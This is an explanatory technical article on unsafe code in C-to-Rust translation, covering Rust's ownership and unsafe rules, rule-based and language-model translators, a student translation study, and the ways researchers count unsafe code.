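# Unsafe blocks in language-model translation of C code to Rust

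## What the Rust compiler checks and what "unsafe" allows

C-to-Rust translation converts programs from C, which leaves memory handling to the programmer, into Rust, a newer language for the same low-level work whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Rule-based tools have done this for years, and large language models now do it too. Rust's `unsafe` keyword marks an unsafe block, where the programmer may use a few operations that the compiler cannot check. With enough of these blocks, a translator can keep C's pointers nearly unchanged and still produce Rust that compiles. Whether a translation makes a program safer therefore depends on how much of its code is inside unsafe blocks and what that code does.

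### Why translate C

A C program can compute any memory address and read or write the data there. The language does not stop it from reading past the end of an array or using memory it has already released (a use-after-free). Attackers can exploit such mistakes to read secrets or corrupt the program. Hong and Ryu (2025), in *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, attribute about 70% of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's codebase to memory bugs, and give Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, as the standard example.

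*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attempts to limit the harm from memory errors in C, including sandboxes, bug-finding tools, coding standards and compilers that scramble memory layouts. Each helped in some cases, but none removed the underlying errors. Compilers can also add run-time checks that give C full memory safety, but *Translating C To Rust* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown at 50% or more, and production systems often omit the checks. Rust does most of its checking before the program runs. It needs no garbage collector (a background process that looks for unused memory), and its speed is close to C's. Rust and C code can call each other, so a team can replace an old system piece by piece.

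The White House cyber office also encouraged developers to adopt memory-safe languages in 2024, and in June 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency published a joint guide to them. CISA's announcement, *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), describes these languages as the most comprehensive mitigation for such vulnerabilities.

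A great deal of old C code remains, and in 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) to automate most of the work of translating it. According to DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024), the aim is Rust of the quality and style that a skilled Rust developer would write. The programme manager, Dan Wallach, said there that anyone can ask a chatbot to translate C into safe Rust, and that the answer is often very good, "but not always". TRACTOR teams combine language models with program analysis, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests what they build, scoring translations for functional correctness, safety, performance and idiomatic style, roughly in that order of importance. Okhravi and colleagues state that turning C into wholly unsafe Rust to get round the compiler's checks brings no safety benefit.

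### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

Every value in Rust has one owner at a time, normally a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, usually at the closing brace of the block that declares it, Rust frees the value's memory. If the program assigns the value to another variable or passes it to a function, ownership moves, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. The Rust Project's *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter of the textbook by the language's maintainers, shows why with a string. After `let s2 = s1;` both variables hold the same address, so if both stayed valid, both would free the same memory at the end of the block. That is a double free, a classic C bug. Rust treats `s1` as dead from that line on, and only `s2` frees anything. (Integers and other small fixed-size values are exempt; Rust simply copies them.)

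Borrowing relaxes the ownership rules, which alone would prevent two parts of a program from reading the same data. A reference gives access to a value without owning it. A `&T` reference only allows reading a value of type `T`, while a `&mut T` reference also allows changing it. At any point, a value may have any number of read-only references or a single mutable one, but not both.

An example from Li and colleagues illustrates the rule. A program takes a mutable reference to the first element of a growable array, empties the array, then writes through the old reference. The equivalent C code compiles, and the write may land in memory that no longer belongs to the array. The Rust compiler rejects the Rust version.

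A lifetime is the stretch of code over which a reference must remain valid. It has to fit inside the lifetime of the value's owner, so no reference can point to memory that the owner has already freed. The borrow checker is the part of the compiler that enforces these rules.

Some checks happen at run time. When the compiler cannot determine whether an array index is within range, it inserts a test. If the test fails, the program panics, meaning it stops in a controlled way with an error message. Some library types, such as `RefCell`, enforce the borrowing rule at run time for programs that need to modify the same data through more than one reference.

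### The operations that need an unsafe context

The compiler's analysis is conservative, so it rejects some safe programs because it cannot prove that they are safe. The Rust Project's *Unsafe Rust* gives the example of a function that splits an array into two non-overlapping halves and returns a mutable reference to each. The borrow checker reports an error because it detects two mutable borrows of the same array but cannot determine that they don't overlap. The standard library's version of the function uses an unsafe block to avoid this error. The unsafe keyword also exists to let programs interact directly with hardware or an operating system.

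The same chapter lists five things that a programmer can do only in an unsafe context:

- dereference a raw pointer, that is, read or write the memory at a C-style address whose validity the compiler does not track
- call an unsafe function, which includes nearly every C function
- read or write a mutable static, a global variable that any part of the program can change
- implement an unsafe trait (a trait is a set of methods that a type provides; an unsafe one carries a condition the compiler cannot verify)
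- read a field of a union, a type whose fields all share the same bytes.

The Rust Project's *Unsafety*, part of the language's reference manual, also lists declaring foreign functions, applying certain attributes, and calling some functions compiled for special processor features. It excludes writing to a union field, which is safe.

Raw pointers matter most for translation from C. These pointers, written `*const T` and `*mut T`, may be null, point to freed memory, or point to the same place as any number of other pointers. Safe Rust code can create a raw pointer, but dereferencing it requires `unsafe`.

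Programmers often say that `unsafe` turns off the borrow checker. It doesn't. Klabnik, in *You can't turn off the borrow checker in Rust*, tests the idea with a few lines much like these:

```rust
let mut x = 5;
unsafe {
    let y = &x;
    let z = &mut x;
    println!("{}", y);
}
```

This fails with the same error as it would outside the block, because `y` and `z` are references and the compiler checks references everywhere. If the program had used two raw pointers to `x`, the compiler would have accepted both. So wrapping a line in `unsafe` doesn't fix a borrow error. The translator has to replace the references with raw pointers, and the borrow checker then no longer tracks those accesses.

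The `unsafe` keyword has two uses. On a function, `unsafe fn` marks that callers must meet some condition the compiler does not check. For example, the library function `get_unchecked` returns an array element without testing the index, so its caller must make sure the index is in range. By writing an unsafe block, the programmer asserts that all such conditions hold for the operations inside it. The Rust Project's *The unsafe keyword* describes the function as creating a proof obligation and the block as discharging it. The compiler requires the block but cannot test whether the assertion is true.

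By default, the whole body of an unsafe function also counts as an unsafe block, which makes unsafe code harder to count. In Rust's 2024 edition (editions are optional revisions of the language's rules), the compiler warns when an unsafe function performs an unsafe operation outside an explicit unsafe block.

A safe function can have an unsafe block inside it too, as the array-splitting function does, and its callers need not know. Such code is sound if no use of it from safe Rust can cause undefined behaviour. Soundness is up to the author. Here is a function that compiles and is unsound:

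```rust
fn read(p: *const i32) -> i32 {
    unsafe { *p }
}
```

A Rust function that dereferences a raw pointer inside an unsafe block can still be declared safe. Declaring it safe means that any caller may pass it any pointer, including a null one, but the compiler doesn't check that the function handles every pointer safely. A translation can therefore declare all its functions safe and still expose their callers to the memory errors possible in C.

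### Foreign functions and undefined behaviour

Rust code calls C code through the foreign function interface, or FFI. The programmer lists the C functions and their argument types in an `extern "C"` block and can then call them from Rust. Calls to these functions are unsafe by default because the compiler cannot check the declarations against the C code, and C code lacks Rust's guarantees. Since Rust's 2024 edition, the block itself must be marked `unsafe`, and the programmer may mark harmless functions in it as `safe`. For example, the square-root function `sqrt` can be marked safe because it accepts any number, but `strlen`, which measures the length of a string, cannot because it needs a valid pointer.

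C code can also call Rust. A Rust function declared with `extern "C"` follows the C ABI, the convention for how C programs pass arguments and lay out data in machine code. This matters when a Rust library has to replace a C library used by programs that will not be rewritten. Those programs will still pass raw pointers, which the Rust code must dereference somewhere. In the TRACTOR benchmark, a translated executable only has to reproduce the original's input and output, so its internals can change, but a translated library must keep the original function names and signatures, which Okhravi and colleagues say requires some unsafe code.

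These precautions exist because of undefined behaviour, an operation after which the language guarantees nothing about what the program does. The program may crash, return nonsense or seem to work for years, and the compiler may optimise on the assumption that the operation never happens. According to the Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined*, undefined behaviour in a C function makes the entire program undefined, including the Rust code that called it. Safe Rust cannot cause undefined behaviour, but unsafe Rust can, by following an invalid pointer, letting two threads race for the same data, or calling a function under the wrong ABI.

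Rust's list of undefined behaviours is shorter than C's, but it includes at least one that is easy to introduce when translating C. While a `&mut` reference is in use, no unrelated pointer may access the same memory. Pointers in C programs often overlap, usually legally. If a translator turns one of two overlapping pointers into a `&mut` reference and leaves the other raw, it can introduce undefined behaviour that the original program didn't have. The compiler may accept the result because the conversion happens inside an unsafe block.

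### One bug, three versions

Take a C function that should return the last element of an array of `n` integers. C counts from zero, so the last element is `a[n-1]`, but the programmer has written `a[n]`:

```c
int last(const int *a, size_t n) {
    return a[n];
}
```

Given the array 10, 20, 30 and a length of 3, the function reads the bytes just after the 30. This is undefined behaviour, and in practice the caller will probably get whatever number is there. The function compiles, which shows that its types fit together: `a` is a pointer to integers, `n` is a number that can serve as an index, and the result is an integer. C's type system cannot express that `a` points to `n` integers, so the compiler cannot check this.

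A literal translation keeps the pointer:

```rust
unsafe fn last(a: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    unsafe { *a.add(n) }
}
```

This compiles as well, and makes the same out-of-bounds read. The expression `a.add(n)` is allowed to compute an address just past the end of the array, but the asterisk then reads from that address, which is not allowed. Google's *Dereferencing Raw Pointers*, part of a Rust course, lists the conditions for dereferencing a raw pointer, including that it must be non-null, lie within a single allocated object, and point to something the program has not yet freed. This code violates the second condition, which the programmer was responsible for checking. The compiler checks that the types fit and that the unsafe operation is in an unsafe context. The borrow checker also runs, but the function contains no references for it to examine. The advantage over C is that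 the `unsafe` label shows a person hunting for the bug which lines to read first.

The third version takes a slice, a reference that carries the array's length along with its address:

```rust
fn last(a: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    a[a.len()]
}
```

This function also compiles, but when it runs, it panics with the message "index out of bounds: the len is 3 but the index is 3" instead of returning memory from outside the slice. Provided that the compiler and the unsafe code in the standard library are sound, successful compilation guarantees that the function cannot read outside any slice that safe code passes to it. It does not guarantee that the function returns the last element, and this one never returns anything. The compiler catches the easiest errors of this kind, such as a constant index of 5 into a fixed array of three elements, but a slice's length is generally unknown until the program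 runs.

Changing the index to `n - 1` fixes all three versions unless the array is empty. In that case, the subtraction in C wraps around to a very large number and the function still reads outside the array. The raw-pointer Rust version panics at the subtraction in a debug build, where Rust checks arithmetic by default, but an ordinary release build omits that check, so the function reads outside the array as it does in C. The slice version panics in both builds.

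It is less clear what a faithful translation of the faulty function should do. The TRACTOR benchmark takes the compiled C program as its reference, so if the C code reliably produces some output, even through undefined behaviour, the Rust should produce it too. By that standard, the panicking slice could count as an error. The automated scoring skips test inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour, so it does not settle the question. Okhravi and colleagues leave open which response is best, but regard a silent change in the program's behaviour as the worst. A panic is not silent, but it is still a failure for a server that must stay up.

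### C2Rust

The best-known rule-based translator, C2Rust, produces code of the second kind almost everywhere. It converts C's syntax piece by piece, so that a declaration such as `int x;` becomes `let x: i32;`, and it keeps C's pointers, C's types and calls to C's own library. Rust supports all of these, but mostly as unsafe features. The output behaves like the original program, and Hong and Ryu report that Huawei and some open-source projects have used the tool to migrate code. Okhravi and colleagues print what it makes of the traditional first program, which does nothing but display a greeting. Three lines of ordinary Rust would be enough. C2Rust writes eleven, and this one does the printing:

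```rust
printf(b"Hello_World\n\0" as *const u8 as *const libc::c_char);
```

The line builds the greeting as raw bytes ending in a zero, as C requires, casts it to a raw pointer and passes it to `printf`, C's printing function. An `extern` block earlier in the file declares `printf` through the FFI. The block lacks the `unsafe` keyword that the 2024 edition requires, so the program compiles only under an earlier edition. The old C `main` is now named `main_0`, and it has to be an unsafe function because it calls a C function without using an unsafe block. A new `main`, declared as a safe function, calls `main_0` inside an unsafe block. The file opens with an instruction that silences seven kinds of compiler warning.

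This program is safe because the string is valid and `printf` will print it. But the compiler can't verify this, so a reader must check it by hand. A Rust programmer would have written `println!("Hello World");`, which needs no unsafe code.

The loss is more serious when a program manages its own memory. Hong and Ryu describe a C function that takes a pointer to a fraction and converts the fraction to an integer. After the function returns, its caller changes the fraction. If a maintainer later edits the function so that it also frees the fraction, the C code still compiles, and the caller writes to freed memory. The same mistake compiles in C2Rust's translation, which passes the fraction as a `*mut` pointer between two unsafe functions.

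Hong and Ryu's improved version stores the fraction in a `Box`, Rust's owning pointer, and passes the function a plain reference, which does not allow it to free the fraction. For the function to free the fraction, a maintainer would have to change it to take the `Box`. Ownership would then move into the function, and the compiler would reject the caller's next use of the fraction. To write Hong and Ryu's version, a translator has to know which pointer is responsible for freeing the fraction, and a C pointer's type does not include that information.

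## Why C code becomes unsafe Rust, and which of it could be avoided

A C pointer's type does not specify who frees the memory, how many elements it points to, whether it may be null, or which other pointers reach the same data. The Rust compiler needs these facts to accept a safe pointer, but it accepts a raw pointer without any of them. *Translating C to Safe Rust* (Emre, 2022) traces the unsafe code in translated programs to this missing information. A careful reader of the C program could often supply it, but in other cases the task itself requires an unsafe operation.

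### Avoidable and unavoidable unsafe code

Unsafe code is avoidable if a safe version exists with the same required behaviour and interface, and unavoidable otherwise. Finding such a version proves that the unsafe code was avoidable, but a tool's failure to find one does not prove that none exists.

The `unsafe` keyword is easiest to avoid on functions that do nothing unsafe. C2Rust marks every function it translates as `unsafe`. In *Translating C to Safer Rust*, Emre, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) examined its output for 12 open-source programs and found that about 6% of the functions marked `unsafe` had no unsafe behaviour. A translator can delete the keyword from these functions.

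The unsafe call to `printf` in C2Rust's greeting program is avoidable too, because `println!` does the same job. The standard library uses unsafe code internally, but its maintainers are responsible for showing that this code is sound. An unsafe block that a translator writes to split an array in two is likewise avoidable, because the library already has a safe function for that.

If a device driver has to write to a hardware register at a fixed address, some code must write through a raw pointer, whether in the driver or in a library it uses.

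Whether unsafe code is avoidable depends on the translation's requirements. Replacing a raw pointer with safe array access can add a bounds check, which is acceptable if the translation only has to produce the same output as the C program. If the check would break a strict time limit, the raw pointer may be unavoidable. Translators rarely receive these requirements, so anyone who labels unsafe code avoidable is also deciding which properties of the C program matter.

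### C idioms and their safe counterparts

Emre and colleagues counted 76,416 raw pointer dereferences in the 12 translated programs, which total about 650,000 lines of Rust. Uses of mutable globals came next with 9,119, followed by 7,489 calls to external functions (excluding `malloc` and `free`) and 1,295 reads of union fields. The raw pointers come from several C habits, each with its own remedy.

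**Pointer arithmetic.** When a C program passes an array to a function, the function receives a pointer to the first element, and `a[i]` reads the element `i` places after it. C2Rust translates this to `*a.offset(i)`, which is unsafe. The safe version takes a slice and an index, and replaces a pointer that moves through a buffer with an index or an iterator. This adds a run-time bounds check. The translator also has to find the array's length, which the C program may store in another variable or a struct field, or mark only with a zero byte at the end of the data.

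**Aliased pointers in linked structures.** In a doubly linked list, both neighbours of a node point to it, so neither can be its sole owner. C2Rust keeps these links as raw pointers. A safe translation can use `Rc`, a pointer type that counts the pointers sharing a value and frees the value when the count reaches zero, together with `RefCell`, which checks borrowing at run time. Updating the counts takes time, and the program may panic if it borrows a node twice. Nodes in a cycle are never freed unless the programmer makes some of the links weak, so that they aren't counted.

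The other common choice is an arena, a single array that owns all the nodes, with integer indices as links. This satisfies the borrow checker, but the index of a deleted node may later refer to a new node stored in the same slot. Emre considers the choice between these designs specific to each application and leaves it out of his automatic method.

**Manual allocation.** C2Rust goes on calling C's `malloc` and `free`. Safe Rust uses `Box` for a single object and `Vec` for a growable array, and frees both automatically. Zhang, David and colleagues (2023), in *Ownership guided C to Rust translation*, give the example of a function that adds a node to the front of a list:

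```c
void push(struct List *list, int new_data) {
    struct Node *new_node = malloc(sizeof(struct Node));
    new_node->data = new_data;
    new_node->next = list->head;
    list->head = new_node;
}
```

A Rust programmer might write:

```rust
fn push(list: &mut List, new_data: i32) {
    let old_head = list.head.take();
    list.head = Some(Box::new(Node { data: new_data, next: old_head }));
}
```

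When C code adds a node to the front of a linked list, `list->head` and `new_node->next` briefly point to the same node. Rust does not allow two owners even for a moment, so `take` moves the old head out and leaves `None` behind. This adds little run time, but a C program can test whether `malloc` failed and carry on, whereas `Box::new` normally aborts the program when memory runs out. Programs that allocate one large block and divide it among several pointers need a redesign, because a `Box` owns its whole allocation.

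**Null pointers.** Safe references are never null, so a pointer that may be null becomes an `Option`, which is either `Some(value)` or `None`. This takes no extra memory for references and boxes, because Rust represents `None` as the null address, but every use has to handle `None`. Many programmers call `unwrap`, which panics on `None`, whereas dereferencing the null pointer in C would have been undefined behaviour.

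C2Rust turns mutable globals into `static mut` variables. A global counter can instead become an atomic integer, which several threads can update safely, and larger data can go behind a lock such as `Mutex`. Both add some run-time work. Passing the data as an argument avoids most of that work but changes the signature of every function the data passes through. Hong and Ryu explain that a C lock is separate from the data it protects, while a Rust lock contains the data, so the translator has to work out which lock belongs to which data.

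Most of the unions that Emre and colleagues inspected came with a tag, a separate value that records which field is in use. A Rust `enum` combines the tag and the data, and the compiler makes the program check the tag before reading the data. A mechanical conversion would check the tag twice, because it would also keep the C program's own check.

C programmers use `void*`, a pointer to data of unspecified type, to write one function for many types. Rust has generics for this purpose, but they make the program larger because the compiler makes a copy of the function for each type. The translator must also find every type that the program passes through the pointer.

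**Calls into C libraries.** Seven functions, mostly for printing, comparing strings and copying memory, account for 52% of the external calls in the 12 programs, so a few safe replacements could eliminate many of these calls. The replacements do not always behave exactly like the C functions. For example, Rust's standard strings must be valid UTF-8, while a C string can hold any bytes except zero. If a library has no Rust equivalent, the unsafe call has to stay until someone translates the library.

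### Why the safe version needs changes in many functions

A translator can write the raw-pointer version of a function from that function's C source alone, but the safe version also depends on code elsewhere. If `last` from the earlier example accepts a slice, every caller must have a slice to pass. A caller that received the array as a raw pointer must either change its own signature, which affects its callers in turn, or build the slice in an unsafe block.

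Data types spread the work further. Emre and colleagues give an example with two structs, one of which points to the other:

```rust
struct Foo { value: *const i32 }
struct Bar { foo: *const Foo }
```

Replacing the raw pointers with references requires lifetimes, written `'a` and `'b`:

```rust
struct Foo<'a> { value: &'a i32 }
struct Bar<'a, 'b> { foo: &'b Foo<'a> }
```

`Bar` now needs a lifetime parameter because of a pointer inside `Foo`, and any type that contains a `Bar` may need one too. In the 12 programs, 77% of raw pointer declarations were involved in more than one cause of unsafety, so a pointer that no longer comes from `malloc` may still have to stay raw because another function does arithmetic on it.

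Language models make this harder because they can handle only a limited length of code, as *C2SAFERRUST* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) notes. Many tools therefore cut a program into pieces. Li and colleagues tried two such tools with 2024 models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When two pieces contained the same function, the models often gave it incompatible types, and the researchers could not merge the results into a program that compiled.

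Setting all the function signatures in advance prevents such conflicts. But if the tool takes them from C2Rust, they are full of raw pointers, and the model has to write unsafe code to read a function's arguments. The model can't avoid this unsafe code while translating the function, because the interface is fixed, but it might be avoided entirely if the signatures were changed across the whole program.

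### What rule-based tools could convert

Before language models, researchers tried to remove raw pointers from C2Rust's output using program analysis. Their success rates seem contradictory because the studies counted different sets of pointers.

Emre and colleagues built Laertes, which handles only pointers that are unsafe because they lack ownership and lifetime information. It rewrites them all as references, runs the compiler, and uses the errors to correct its guesses. If a reference outlives the value it borrows, Laertes tries an owning `Box`. If two mutable references conflict, it turns them back into raw pointers, along with every pointer that exchanges values with them. It repeats this until the program compiles.

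Laertes converted 1,263 of 15,185 raw pointer declarations, or 8.3%. Only 1,448 were eligible for conversion, and it converted 87% of those. Some later accounts confuse the eligible share with the converted share. For example, Li and colleagues write that static analysis can convert about 11% of raw pointers, but in Emre's thesis 11% is the share that is eligible.

Crown, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, infers ownership before it changes any code. For each pointer at each point in the program, it determines whether the pointer is responsible for freeing its target. In `push`, the call to `malloc` makes `new_node` the owner, and the last line passes ownership to `list->head`. Crown turns such facts into logical constraints, and a solver looks for an assignment that satisfies all of them. Crown then converts the owning pointers to `Box`.

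The 37% usually cited for Crown is the median share of raw pointer declarations it converted to safe ones across 20 programs, counting only mutable pointers to single objects. Crown leaves array pointers raw because it does not determine array lengths. It converted every counted pointer in four small data-structure programs, but only 21% in brotli, Google's compression library and the largest program in the set. It converted about 29% of the counted pointers in all 20 programs combined. The median for pointer uses was 62%.

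Neither tool showed how far such methods could go if the other problems, such as pointer arithmetic and external calls, were solved. Emre, Boyland and colleagues (2023) tested this by simulation in *Aliasing Limits on Translating C to Safe Rust*. They replaced those operations with stand-ins that no longer compute the right results but preserve which pointers share data and for how long. This made all 8,537 pointers in 14 programs eligible for Laertes, which converted 12% of them.

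The main reason was that raw pointers spread. If a program assigns one pointer to another, Laertes requires both to have the same type, so one pointer that must stay raw makes the other raw too, and so on through the program. In tmux, a terminal program with 4,635 pointers, four raw pointers can be enough to keep 85% of them raw. An improved version of Laertes let a safe pointer turn into a raw one where the data reaches unsafe code, so the pointers before that point could stay safe. This raised the conversion rate to 21%. A looser version reached 24%, but it could create undefined behaviour by letting a raw pointer and a reference reach the same memory.

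This is the basis for the claim that 79% of pointers are beyond such techniques. The figure is correct for these 14 programs, but it is optimistic about the tool because the simulation ignores every other obstacle. Some of those pointers may still be avoidable, since Emre and colleagues modelled only low-level rewrites that keep the program's data flow. They did not consider replacing a C library with a Rust one, putting globals behind locks, or reorganising the program to suit the borrow checker.

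Later tools report results that can't be compared directly. *PR2* (2025), which uses a language model to rewrite pointers, removed 13% of local raw pointers in 28 programs. *Scylla* (Fromherz, 2024) instead translates only a subset of C to safe Rust, sometimes after small changes to the C code, and the result performs much like the original.

### How people translate the same code

People who were free to redesign did much better at removing unsafe code. Li and colleagues studied undergraduates on a computer security course, most of them new to Rust. Each had 20 days to translate one of eight C programs, which ranged from 322 to 536 lines and included text utilities and two small libraries. The course forbade `unsafe` but allowed any tool, including language models. The 33 students who agreed to take part produced 31 translations that compiled, all in safe Rust.

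One of the programs, `fmt`, has a function that centres lines of text. A pointer `p1` marks the start of the line and moves forward past any leading blanks, while the function uses a second pointer, `p2`, to go through the line and replace tabs with spaces. No translation can keep this structure and turn both pointers into references, because the function changes the text through `p2` while `p1` is still in use.

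The students avoided the problem by restructuring the code. Some used Rust's string methods, which made `p2` unnecessary. Others left the original line unchanged and built a new one. Across the study, 25 translations dropped aliasing pointers in this way and 13 copied data to separate them. None used reference counting for data on the heap or stack.

The students rewrote other C idioms just as freely. Nineteen replaced mutable globals with local data passed to the functions that needed it, while four used atomics and three used locks or other run-time checks. The students replaced about 37% of C library calls with a single safe Rust method and another 39% with a short expression. They dropped about 8% of the calls because Rust manages the memory or other resource itself.

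Laertes and Crown, run on the eight C programs that the students translated, left at least 95% of data references as raw pointers on average. The tools' output still had two of the three known memory vulnerabilities in the C code. The students' translations had none, because Rust caught two at run time and ruled out the third at compile time. Safety did not slow the programs much. The researchers timed the student translation that matched each C program most closely. Five of the eight ran faster than the C, and the worst took about 40% longer.

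Most translations passed their translators' own tests, but none was fully equivalent to the original C program. When Li and colleagues automatically generated unusual inputs, the output differed from the C program's on 68% of the tests on average. The study therefore does not strictly prove that all the unsafe code in these programs was avoidable, since a safe version has to keep the required behaviour.

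Still, few of the differences look like a reason to use `unsafe`. Some arose because the Rust program stopped at a memory error where the C program continued. Many came from text that was not valid UTF-8, and Rust has a safe type, `OsString`, for such text. The developers of uutils, a mature Rust rewrite of the GNU command-line utilities, use `OsString` in their versions of these programs.

### Libraries that must keep their C interface

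The students were also free to change interfaces. In urlparser, one of the two libraries, an average of 3 of the functions they kept had signatures similar to the originals, and 15 did not. Existing C programs could not link to such a translation without changes. A library that must keep its C ABI needs some unsafe code to read the raw pointers it receives.

Very little of the library has to be unsafe, however. Here is `last` again, with its C interface intact:

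```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn last(a: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let items = unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(a, n) };
    last_item(items)
}

fn last_item(items: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    items[items.len() - 1]
}
```

The attribute on the first line preserves the function's name so that C programs can find it. The unsafe block turns the pointer and length into a slice, and the code after it is safe. In a real library, the safe part might run to thousands of lines, and any raw pointers in it that the interface doesn't require could be avoided.

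Errors can still occur at the boundary with C. A caller that passes the wrong length can cause an out-of-bounds read. C callers also often pass a null pointer and a length of zero for an empty array. `from_raw_parts` forbids null pointers even when the length is zero, so a real wrapper would check for null first. A panic that reaches the boundary aborts the whole process, including the calling C program.

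How much the C interface constrains the Rust library's internals depends on the interface's data types. If the header file gives C programs only the name of a struct, the Rust library can store any type behind the pointer. It can create a `Box`, return it as a raw pointer, and turn it back into a `Box` when the caller asks to free it. If the header also lists the fields, C programs may read and change them directly, so the struct has to keep C's layout and raw pointers. Laertes does not rewrite structs that belong to an external interface, because outside code may keep references to them or be responsible for freeing them.

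### Unsafe code that people write themselves

Handwritten Rust also contains unsafe code, much of it needed to use C code. Emre and colleagues summarise two studies from 2020. Astrauskas and colleagues surveyed open-source Rust and found that most unsafe code was simple and well encapsulated, and that 44.6% of unsafe function definitions were bindings to foreign functions, used to link to C libraries. Qin and colleagues found that the most common purpose of unsafe code, at 42%, was to reuse existing code, including C code.

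These figures describe why programmers used `unsafe`, but not whether they had to. A program needs bindings to a C library for as long as it depends on that library, but a safe translation of the library would remove the need for them. C2Rust's output, by contrast, contains unsafe code because the tool copied the C program's structure, and no programmer decided that any particular block was necessary.

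## How unsafe code is counted

Researchers measure unsafe code in several ways, and a translation can improve by one measure while getting worse by another. *ENCRUST* (2026) describes a system that uses the language model GPT-4o to rewrite C2Rust's output one function at a time. On `cat`, the Unix program that prints files, the system cut raw pointer dereferences from 317 to 170, but the number of function calls inside unsafe code rose from 1,038 to 1,076. The system puts rewritten functions behind wrappers that accept C's types, and each call to a wrapper is unsafe.

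### Keywords, samples and lines

The simplest measure is the number of times the word `unsafe` appears in the source. A text search is enough to get this count, but it gives a one-line unsafe block the same weight as a thousand-line unsafe function.

The keyword count also depends on the Rust edition. Besides the extra keywords inside unsafe functions and on `extern` blocks, the 2024 edition requires `unsafe` on attributes such as `no_mangle`, which keeps a function's name visible to C programs, according to the Rust Project's *Unsafe attributes*. Exporting a name can crash a program made only of safe code, as happens on most Unix-like systems when the exported function is called `malloc`. Rust's upgrade command, `cargo fix --edition`, can add these keywords automatically, so a program's count can rise without any change in its behavior.

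The unsafe rate is the share of translated samples (functions, files or whole programs) that contain any unsafe code. The measure suits benchmarks of short, separate programs, many of which need no unsafe code. It is of little use for a large program, because a single unsafe block in ten thousand lines gives the same result as raw C2Rust output.

The unsafe line rate is the share of lines that are in an unsafe context, and papers compute it differently. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a ratio within each sample, so its figure for a whole benchmark is presumably an average of those ratios. *AdaTrans* (2026) pools the lines of all output files before dividing. Suppose a translator produces a 10-line file with 5 unsafe lines and a 990-line file with 10. The average of the two ratios is about 25.5%, while the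 pooled rate is 1.5%.

The count also depends on whether the body of an unsafe function is included. In C2Rust's greeting program, the function `main_0` is declared `unsafe` but contains no unsafe block. A tool that looked only for explicit blocks would find no unsafe lines in it.

None of these measures shows whether the translation works, so papers usually also report the compilation success rate, which is the share of translations that the Rust compiler accepts, and computational accuracy, which is the share of translations whose outputs match the reference on the test inputs. Some papers calculate the compilation success rate over functions instead of programs. In *ENCRUST*, a function counts as a failure if the system had to keep C2Rust's version of it, even though the whole program still compiles.

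### Five counts of unsafe constructs

Nitin and colleagues evaluated C2SaferRust, their system for rewriting C2Rust's output with a language model, using five counts:

- raw pointer declarations, where the program gives something the type `*const T` or `*mut T`, including function parameters and struct fields
- raw pointer dereferences, which the tool identifies by checking types, so that it does not count ordinary references
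- unsafe lines, meaning all lines in unsafe blocks and in the bodies of unsafe functions
- unsafe calls, meaning function calls within unsafe blocks
- unsafe casts, meaning type conversions within unsafe blocks, such as turning one kind of pointer into another.

The first two measures come from the evaluation of Laertes, the rule-based pointer rewriter. *ENCRUST* uses all five because a tool can remove unsafe blocks but leave the pointer declarations, or remove dereferences but leave the unsafe block that contained them.

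A raw pointer declaration is the least direct sign of danger, since safe Rust can create a raw pointer but not dereference it. The count can also rise without the program becoming less safe. In `pwd`, which prints the current directory, C2SaferRust raised the number of declarations in the functions that the tests cover from 38 to 40. Nitin and colleagues explain that the count includes a pointer only if the program gives it a name. Converting a string to a raw pointer and passing it straight to a function adds nothing to the count, but storing the pointer in a variable first adds one.

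The line count has a similar weakness. A hundred-line unsafe function adds a hundred unsafe lines even if only one of them does anything the compiler cannot check. Moving the other 99 out of the unsafe context helps a reviewer see where to look, but it removes no dangerous operation. A translator can also lower the count by writing shorter code. For example, C2Rust produces branches that can never run, such as `if 0 != 0`, and C2SaferRust deletes them. This lowers the count, although the deleted lines could never have caused a memory error.

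### SAFE% and RUST%

Sartakov (2026), in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, measured how much of C2Rust's output remained as a language model rewrote it piece by piece. He calls the method a "Ship-of-Theseus" translation, after the ship whose owners replaced every plank. His program was iodine, which carries internet traffic inside the queries that computers use to look up domain names. He tracked progress with two percentages:

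```text
SAFE% = 100 × (1 − (EX + NM) / (EX₀ + NM₀))
RUST% = 100 × (1 − (PA + DU) / (PA₀ + DU₀))
```

EX is the number of `unsafe extern "C"` function declarations, and NM is the number of `no_mangle` attributes. PA counts raw pointer arithmetic, and DU counts what Sartakov calls deep unsafe operations, such as copying a block of memory without checks. A subscript zero means the count is for the original C2Rust output.

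The iodine program started with 178 EX, 73 NM, 319 PA and 144 DU. At the end, 5 EX and 6 NM remained, or 11 of the original 251 interface markers, which gives a SAFE% of 95%. The program still had 99 PA and 99 DU, which gives a RUST% of 57%.

A SAFE% of 95 therefore means that 95% of the markers of a C interface are gone, not that 95% of the code is safe. Neither formula includes plain dereferences or mutable globals, and Sartakov counted the 37 mutable globals separately.

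He left out the number of `unsafe` keywords because good rewriting can increase it. A C2Rust function needs one keyword on its declaration to cover its whole body. A careful rewrite makes the function safe and puts a narrow block around each remaining call to C, so a function with three such calls goes from one keyword to three. The objection is sound in principle, but it is unclear whether it mattered much for iodine, where the number of unsafe blocks in the client half of the program fell from about 86 to 40.

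### Counting operations inside the compiler

The TRACTOR evaluators at MIT Lincoln Laboratory count unsafe operations instead of keywords or lines. Their tool instruments the Rust compiler, which already identifies the operations that need an unsafe context so that it can reject them elsewhere. According to Okhravi and colleagues, the operations it reports include calls to unsafe functions, raw pointer dereferences, uses of mutable statics and inline assembly (processor instructions written directly into the program). Safe lines inside an unsafe block don't add to the total, and splitting one block into three doesn't change it.

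The total still gives every operation the same weight, so a call to `printf` with a fixed greeting counts as much as a write through a pointer whose position depends on network data.

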